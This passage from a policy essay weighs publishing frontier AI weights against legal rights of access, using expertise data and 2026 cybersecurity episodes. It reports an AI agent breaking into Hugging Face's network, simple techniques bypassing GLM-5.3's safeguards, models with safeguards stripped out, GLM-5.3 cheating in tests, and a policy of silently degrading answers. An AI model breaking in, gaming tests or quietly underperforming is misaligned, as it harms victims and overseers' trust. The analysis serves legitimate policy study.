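The Commission acts through its AI Office, which can demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documents must describe the model's design, the training process, and the type, origin and preparation of the data. If these aren't enough, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may then demand access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source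 code". A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

This wording is broad enough to support a demand for white-box access, though it doesn't mention weights or training data. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, expressly give authorities full access to training datasets. A developer could argue that lawmakers would have written the same thing for general-purpose models if they had meant it. The office could still ask detailed questions about the data, but developers might contest a demand to search it.

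The public gets much less. Each developer must publish a summary of its training content on a form the Commission issued in July 2025. The developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the websites that supplied the most material, generally the top 10% of domains by volume. A novelist might learn from this that the developer had scraped a site that hosts their work.

American state laws rely on documents from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects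 employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't let officials examine models, so a well-placed employee may be the best check on whether the documents are true.

California's AB 2013, which took effect the same day as SB 53, covers training data. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including their sources, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the company cleaned them. The law applies to many more companies than SB 53 but doesn't give anyone access to the data itself.

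New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it that month as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

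| Law | Who can examine the model | Who can examine the training data | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts it appoints, on demand | Uncertain; the office can demand documents about them | A summary of the training content |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| California AB 2013 | Nobody | Nobody | A high-level summary of the datasets |
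| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | Nobody | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors from 2028, as far as the audit requires | The same auditors, on the same condition | Safety frameworks |

A law can require a developer to undergo an audit without requiring it to hand over model weights. By Brundage and colleagues' standards, an auditor could do a basic audit with an API and a modest number of private documents. The value of the Illinois law will depend on what counts as an audit and whether auditors can insist on more access.

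### Publication or a right of access?

Premise 4 describes the situation well. In early 2026, even the evaluators with the most access had no weights or training data, and independent researchers were using accounts that a company could close. The EU's new power and the American review have improved access for some officials, but neither helps a university researcher who thinks a published safety result is wrong.

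A law can address most of these problems more directly than publication can. It can require a developer to give inspectors white-box access, keep old versions of a model available, exclude evaluators' questions from training, and pay for audits through a common fund, with someone else choosing the auditor. The AI Act already provides for white-box access in broad terms, and legislators could easily add an explicit right to search training data.

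Inspectors with a right to enter a company and ask questions could also learn things that publishing a model doesn't reveal. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a company by its most visible model, because the company may be running a more dangerous one internally, or one with weaker safeguards for a particular customer. Outsiders can't learn about those other models by downloading the public one, nor can they learn how the company protects its weights from theft or what its managers did when a test went badly.

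The case for publication is stronger for independent researchers, since none of the five laws in the table gives them a right to examine anything. Here too, the law could create one. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for data from very large online platforms to study serious risks to society, and the company doesn't have the final say. Harrington and Vermeulen note that this may extend to AI models built into such platforms. Two non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used the Act to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses Copilot, its AI assistant. A similar right to use a research API would let academics examine the newest closed models, although someone would still have to decide which applicants qualify as academics.

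The American review has probably worsened a separate problem, secrecy. The government may well know more about the dangers of these models than it did in 2025, but because it tests them in secret, the public has no more evidence than before. Inspectors could avoid this by publishing their methods and most of their results, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

The lack of access is mainly a reason for stronger legal rights to inspect closed models, and only a weak reason to publish the newest ones. It is a better reason to publish information about training data, where companies have been most secretive and current laws require little more than a summary. Using rights of access also takes people who know what to ask for. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them, which is one reason they would leave most auditing to private firms under public supervision.

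## Whether closed development concentrates expertise in a few firms

A government can't make much use of a right to inspect AI models if it can't find people to inspect them. Premise 5 of the argument for public access says that closed development makes inspectors hard to find because it concentrates expertise in a few firms. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, made this case in his July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He writes that the most capable models, the largest computing clusters and many of the most talented researchers are becoming concentrated in a small number of closed laboratories, so scientists who want to work at the frontier have to join one.

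Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and thinks this is a reason for more of the best researchers to study it. He argues that medicine and aviation progressed because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He also describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a product's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski thinks the problem was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make.

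A company can gather expertise by keeping secrets or by outspending everyone else, and publishing models would address only the secrecy. How much publishing them would help depends on what people need to learn.

### Three kinds of expertise

People can be expert at training large models, evaluating them, or understanding them well enough to regulate them. Anyone with a chatbot account can learn some of this, but even a fully open model isn't enough to learn all of it.

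| Expertise | From an API | From open weights | From a fully open model | From none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training large models | Some fine-tuning, where the company allows it | Unrestricted fine-tuning; compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware | How the developer chose its data and methods; how to repeat parts of the process on a small scale | How to manage a very large training run |
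| Evaluating them | How to write tests and attack safeguards | How to bring out hidden abilities and study activations | How to check for contamination and trace where an ability came from | How the newest closed models differ from open ones |
| Making rules for them | What customers can get a model to do | What happens to safeguards after publication | What a developer can record at each stage, and what the stages cost | How companies secure their models, use them internally and make decisions |

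The volunteers who founded EleutherAI learned to train large models by working in the open. They set out to reproduce GPT-3 without its weights, and learned from OpenAI's paper and their own attempts. For people who want to train models, a detailed account of the method may be more useful than the finished weights.

Evaluators can learn most of their methods, such as fine-tuning and reading activations, on models that are already public. They still need some experience with the newest models, which may have abilities, or ways of hiding abilities, that older models lack. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that research groups without industrial-scale computing may be able to study small models but unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems.

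Officials who write rules don't need to be able to train a model, but they do need to recognize when a company is exaggerating the difficulty of complying. Fully open projects help them do this. For example, Ai2's account of Olmo 3 shows that a developer can save a version of the model after each stage and record how it filtered the data. But officials can't learn from a published model who inside a company can overrule a bad test result. To find that out, a government needs inspectors who can ask questions, or staff who have worked in the laboratories.

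### How much expertise the companies have

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's lead in AI research in *Science* in 2023, and Eastwood summarises their findings for MIT in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Since 2006, companies had increased their hiring of AI researchers eightfold, while the number of university research faculty had barely changed. Companies produced the largest models of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

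Their lead has not shrunk since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of them.

New researchers are split less unevenly between industry and academia. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024 and 31.59% into academia. The number of new PhDs rose 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth to academia. Universities still publish most research on large general-purpose models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from 611 academic institutions and 1,425 from 163 companies and other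 industry institutions. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of expertise because companies don't publish everything they know, but a government that wants advice can ask many people outside the companies.

Government has the greatest shortage, with under 5% of the new PhDs. Companies can pay more than any public body to keep their staff. When Nvidia agreed to buy the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it set aside up to $1 billion in equity to retain the site's employees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Eastwood notes that all US government agencies other than the Department of Defense together allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research in 2021.

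### What open models have done for researchers

The best evidence that openness spreads expertise comes from which models researchers use. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. The study used one open-weight model to list the models in each paper and another to check the results, a kind of research that open models make easy.

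Of the papers published since 2023, 53.6% used at least one open-weight language model and 47.8% used a closed one from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, with many using both. Meta's models appeared in 15,126 papers and Alibaba's in 8,788. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which come with versions saved throughout training, are among the most-used families with about one billion weights. Open models have given thousands of researchers systems whose internals they can examine, though most of these papers are not about safety.

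Closed models have spread almost as widely, which counts against premise 5. Dong and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how unevenly the use of each kind of model is distributed across institutions. The index is 0 if every institution has an equal share of the use and approaches 1 if one institution has nearly all of it. In 2026 it was 0.82 to 0.83 for both closed models and open models with up to 10 billion weights, and 0.90 for open models with more than 70 billion. Anyone may download a large open model, but a university without the right hardware will probably find it easier to pay for an API.

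The pattern is similar for national wealth. In countries where the share of papers using open-weight models was ten percentage points higher, GDP per person was 20 to 33% higher, depending on the year. The link between GDP and model use was weakest for closed models, which Dong and colleagues suggest is because using an API requires no local computing. These are only correlations, but researchers in poorer countries would probably gain less from the publication of a very large model than advocates of openness tend to assume.

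An API has a serious disadvantage for anyone who wants to learn by repeating other people's work, because the provider can shut the model down. By June 2026, about a third of the papers that used closed models from the three companies had relied on at least one that was no longer available. In 1,348 papers, all of those companies' models had been shut down. Open weights would still be available to anyone with the hardware to run them.

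Fully open models have made possible research that couldn't be done with an API or weights alone. Outside researchers have used Ai2's Olmo models to study when a model learns to distinguish tests from real use, and to show that common methods of detecting contamination fail. Ai2 has also shown that skill can make up for some lack of money. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size, on several benchmarks, and attributes this to careful data selection. Because Ai2 publishes its data and methods, others can learn to do the same. However, the reported match covers only some benchmarks, and building a good small model doesn't show that a developer could build the largest ones.

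### Can open models spread power?

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, that openness alone won't reduce the concentration of power in the biggest companies. They agree that very open models allow some oversight and experimentation. But a few companies control most of what an AI system depends on, including data, labour, programming tools and computing power. Even someone with a model that is as open as possible usually has to rent processors from a large cloud company and use tools that large companies developed. If outsiders improve those tools or build products on them, the companies benefit too.

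*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) cites the same argument in its review of research on open models. Two developments in 2026 allow at least a rough test of the argument.

Most of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, now come from a few Chinese companies. This counts partly against Widder, Whittaker and West's argument, since American technology giants no longer decide who gets a strong open model. Chinese developers have also shared some of what they know. Stanley (2025) points out in *Open vs. Closed*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, that DeepSeek published its new training techniques along with its weights.

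Downloads have shifted in a similar way. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, while more than half went to models from unaffiliated users and international online groups. Many of these users and groups adapt or compress other developers' models, so they have learned to alter models, though not necessarily to build them.

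Open-weight models have become much more capable, but the strongest ones still come from a handful of companies, which could stop publishing them, as Meta has hinted it might. These companies also tend to keep their training data private, although people can learn the most about training from models whose data is open. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

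The other test is Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a site with more than 18 million users and 3 million models. Nvidia already supplies more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to pay $12.93 billion. He promised that the site would stay open to every developer and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's chips. He also cited the July letter on open weights, which he co-wrote, and its claim that open weights help to distribute leadership in AI.

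The US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's Hugging Face deal would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia is also in talks about buying or investing more in Reflection AI, which makes open models. Bao reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the department is also reviewing Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. As of 4 December, Nvidia had not completed the Hugging Face deal, which it expects to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

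Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face strongly illustrates Widder, Whittaker and West's argument, though Nvidia may well keep its promises. The company that sells most of the processors for running open models is buying the main site where people find them. Nvidia couldn't take back weights that people have already downloaded, and other sites could host them, but it would control things that are harder to replace, such as the site's records. Longpre and colleagues could measure who has power among open developers only because Hugging Face gave them its internal download history.

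Their argument is much stronger about power than about expertise. A student who fine-tunes one of Alibaba's models on rented Nvidia processors depends on both companies, but can still learn how to find hidden abilities in a model. The student can then use that skill at a university or a regulator, and neither company can take it away.

### How much of the concentration is due to secrecy?

Nobody has measured how much of the concentration comes from secrecy and how much from cost, but the timing suggests that cost matters more for training. Industry pulled ahead while developers still published a lot. In 2020, by Stanford HAI's count, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as with no training code. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models were released with no training code, and four had open-source training code. Secrecy has made industry's lead harder to close,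 but it can't have created most of it.

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes the companies' advantage to data, computing power and people. Publishing a model and everything used to make it would supply only the first of these. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, while the processors for Olmo 3's larger model cost $2.75 million. The second figure leaves out research and salaries, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the difference is so large that a university couldn't repeat a leading laboratory's work even if it had all the laboratory's files. Ai2 has published its methods since 2024, yet universities working on their own made only one notable model in 2025.

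Secrecy explains more of the shortage of people who can evaluate models or write rules for them. Many academics could test a closed model's internals if the company let them, and they could learn a lot from its training records without retraining it. But cost also limits them. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' survey has 8 billion weights, although far larger ones are free to download. Thompson points out that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build another model for comparison, which also takes money.

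Some expertise leaves closed companies because, as Stanley notes, their researchers publish papers and change jobs often, and California restricts contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. He quotes Lambert as saying that companies hire away each other's top staff largely for their ideas. This hiring spreads knowledge mainly among companies that can afford such staff, so it does little to help a regulator.

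Premise 5 is therefore right that a few companies have most of the expertise in training the largest models, but closed development is not the main reason. Access to models matters more for the skills that regulators need most, but much of that access could come from existing open models or supervised work on closed ones.

### What governments could do without any release

Konwinski wants a research commons rather than "openness at all costs". Scientists from different institutions would share frontier-scale computing, the best available models and operational support, and governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest laboratories, but thinks relative scarcity might push researchers towards ideas that those laboratories overlook. Ahmed has suggested something similar to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory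 that many countries fund together.

Public computing already exists on a smaller scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. With $1 billion, which might pay for part of one frontier model, a government could rent processors for more than 350 training runs like the larger Olmo 3 model's. Researchers could use these runs to test different data filters or safeguards and publish everything they learned, without giving attackers access to a frontier model. This would train many more people than one huge run, but it would not teach them how to manage a run of that size.

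Governments could also hire more of these people. AISI's researchers have run experiments on sandbagging, helped to test data filtering with EleutherAI, and examined leading closed models before release. They used open models for some of this work, but no company had to publish its newest weights for it. A regulator could offer the same mix of work and let academics join for a year or two before returning to teaching. It would struggle to match the companies' pay, so it would have to attract staff through interesting work, access to models they couldn't otherwise study, and the freedom to publish their findings.

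## Whether wide access helps society respond to bad actors

Premise 6 of the argument for public access is that society is less able to respond to people who misuse AI when only a few firms have the expertise. Hospitals, banks and small software companies may have to deal with an attack by someone using AI, and they can't wait for a government to hire more experts. The evidence is most extensive in cybersecurity, where both attackers and defenders were using capable models by 2026.

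### The Hugging Face incident

One weekend in July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of the network of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff shut the agent out and replaced the credentials it had taken, but they also had to work out what it had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the record of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

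The security team first sent this record to leading commercial models. The record was full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that CAISI had recently assessed, on its own machines. The team finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and no credentials or attack data left its network.

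Hugging Face didn't know which model powered the agent that had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent ran on OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, which the company had been testing internally with fewer refusals than usual.

People drew different lessons from the incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks concluded that American companies should stop limiting their own models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Hugging Face wrote that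 the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Would vetted access have worked as well?

The models that refused were the versions anyone can buy. By May, Anthropic had begun a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models without some of the filters. OpenAI has a similar program and admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined either program before the attack, the models might well have answered its requests.

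The refusals were also partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published about two weeks before the attack, explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A company that does this needs a quick way to let real defenders through, which Hugging Face didn't have at the time.

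Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Defenders who rely on vetted access also need to apply in advance, since an application sent during an attack may not be answered until the damage is done. Those who haven't planned ahead can still download an open model, provided they have the hardware to run it. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, has 753 billion weights, so a small hospital would probably have to rent servers to run it and send its data to another company.

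But even with vetted access to a hosted model, Hugging Face would have had to send the evidence, which included working credentials, to the provider's servers. If that provider had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would unknowingly have sent the evidence to the company whose models had broken in. OpenAI cooperated with the investigation, and earlier contact might even have helped, but a victim would not want to rely on such cooperation.

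The incident is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. Hugging Face needed a good open model to make sense of the attack, and GLM-5.2 was enough, even though it was only about as good at hacking as closed models released several months earlier. Keeping weights private did not prevent the attack, however, because the developer's own test caused it.

### Project Glasswing

Three months before the break-in, Anthropic began the best-known attempt to help defenders without publishing a model. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other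 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

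Progress was much slower in open-source software, where Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The number of patches was low partly because the project was only weeks old and maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But Anthropic accepts that checking, reporting and fixing all the flaws is now harder than finding them.

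Bruce Schneier, who signed Mozilla's 2023 statement on openness, complains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic simply expected people to trust its figures. The first complaint is fair for open-source projects but not for partners such as Mozilla. As for the second, Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, and six independent security firms had checked most of the sample in the table, but the public still can't verify the total of 10,000.

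Anthropic also decided who could join. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, notes that the launch group conspicuously excluded OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand of them.

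In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three levels of access so that many more security teams could apply. Some people will find it harder than others to qualify. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, as saying that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it. Defenders need research on attacks too, because they have to know what an attacker could do.

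Glasswing is good evidence that restricted access can achieve a lot quickly when the people who have it control important software, but it does little to show that a company can identify everyone who needs help.

### When a government cuts off a closed model

People who rely on a closed model also depend on the government that has power over its developer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

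The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find some software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Outsiders can't easily judge the dispute, because the government didn't publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes.

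On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). All were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for its foreign partners in Glasswing. Some of those partners, which had lost the model through no fault of their own, may have been protecting systems that millions of people use.

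Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and no government could have taken them back from the people who downloaded them. This is an advantage for defenders, particularly outside the United States. A hospital in Brazil or Poland would be sensible to keep a good open model as a backup, even if it normally pays for a better closed one.

The order probably did little practical damage, though. The two models had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on them, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. The order also used the kind of power that opponents of publication want governments to keep. If the Amazon report had revealed a serious danger, an immediate shutdown would have been the right response. A law could reduce the harm to defenders by requiring governments to publish their reasons, hear appeals quickly, and exempt hospitals and other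 essential services wherever they are.

### What attackers gain from open weights

Attackers can use open models too, and they now get capable ones sooner. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

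On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had GLM-5.2 attack a simulated company network, a task AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so an attack on a well-run company would be harder.

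AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns that it cannot use its estimate to predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview, which was an unusually large advance.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later. In September, a team at Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on a test of building a complete working attack from a known browser flaw, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at all of them. In early June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models this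 capable within 6 to 12 months, but the first open one arrived in less than three.

In Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, but could also help defenders.

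Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but others found much the same. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) reports that CAISI's tests support Anthropic's conclusions. The security firm Irregular also recorded successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke its instructions in some of Irregular's tests, which is a reason to be careful with its scores on other tests.

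An attacker can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, found that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. In October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but similar models were still available in November.

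The total alone is weak evidence of danger, because it doesn't show how capable the models are or why people download them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says the tool only turns a model into "an answering machine". The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward replies that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. Woodward seems right, because a ready-made model saves skilled attackers a little time but may give unskilled ones something they could not have made.

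So far there is much more evidence of ability than of harm. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and it is very hard to tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face, for example, had a full record of its own break-in but didn't know which model was used until OpenAI told it.

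Evidence from other attacks is hard to interpret. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* mentions research by the security company Dream that found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. What an agent can do depends on both the model and the software that directs it, so we can't tell from this case how much the attackers gained from open weights.

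### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 was also a trial of staged release, the idea Thinking Machines had set out in July. Z.ai says in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during fine-tuning. The company had trained the model to find flaws, and it also became much better at exploiting them. By Z.ai's own measurements, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

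Z.ai therefore held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It gave selected security partners access under controlled conditions. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and reported that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It argued that a world with open targets "must also have an open shield", but acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

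Two weeks was too short for most of what a delay is supposed to achieve. Glasswing's figures suggest that a maintainer needs about that long to patch one serious flaw, and users then have to install the patch. Anyone with hundreds of new flaws would still have been working on them when the weights came out. The delay doesn't appear to have produced strong safeguards either, given how easily Fasano and colleagues got past them in September. And because Z.ai had announced roughly when it would publish, it would have had to break a public promise to hold the weights back over bad test results.

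*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), another article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent vetting that Anthropic and OpenAI use for their best hacking models. It also cites a joint American and British test in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, achieved it on about 20. The article takes this as a sign that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated. That was reasonable for Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3's results in September made it unwise to generalize to other open models.

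Even so, Z.ai's delay set a useful precedent, because a developer of open-weight models publicly accepted that hacking ability was a reason to wait and gave defenders something to do in the meantime. It would be better for the release to depend on results instead of a date. For example, the developer might publish only once maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws the model had found in widely used software, with a maximum delay so that slow maintainers couldn't hold up the release forever.

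Ion Stoica, who worked on the ZkAudit system for private audits, doubts that restrictions achieve much. He told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere. But Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, and no open model came close to it until late August. In the meantime, Anthropic's partners found thousands of serious flaws. The restriction gave defenders nearly five months, and the value of that time depends on how fast they can use it.

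### What decides the balance between attack and defence

Attackers and defenders need different things from the same model. Epoch AI points out that an attacker has to find a software flaw and then build a working attack on it, while a defender who finds the flaw can fix it without working out how to exploit it. In tests on Firefox in March 2026, Anthropic found that discovering a flaw cost about a tenth as much as building an attack. The attacks it built worked only with some of the browser's normal protections switched off. At that point, wide access to models probably favoured defenders who were willing to use them.

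Cheaper attacks reduce that advantage. AISI estimated that a long run of its network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that didn't get as far. Le Fil IA reports that a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40.

When attempts take few resources, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. GLM-5.3's success rate was 50 in 410, or about 12%. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 73% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some flaws are easy to exploit and others can't be exploited in any number of attempts, but an attacker can move on to an easier flaw.

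Someone who uses a closed model to build an attack risks losing their account and leaves a record that the developer may give to the police. Failed attempts with an open model on a private machine leave no such record. For criminals who could afford either model, this difference may matter more than price.

The speed of patching matters because a flaw stays dangerous until people install the fix. The 410 attempts all involved flaws that the browser's developers already knew about. An attacker with this ability can target people who haven't updated their software, without having to discover a new flaw. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase for this reason. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, since they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

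The number of defenders matters too, especially those who can fix flaws, because finding more flaws won't help much if maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security service used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, a far faster pace than in open-source software. Anthropic explains that these customers were mostly companies repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer. They were using a publicly available model with unpublished weights, not Mythos. Giving many people a decent model may therefore do more for patching than giving a few people the best one, but broad access doesn't require open weights.

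Open weights are most useful to defenders who can't send their code or records to another company, can't pass a vetting process, or can't risk losing access during an attack. There are many such defenders, and last year's best model will often be good enough for them. An attacker facing a well-defended target gains more from having the newest model.

### Why a pathogen is different

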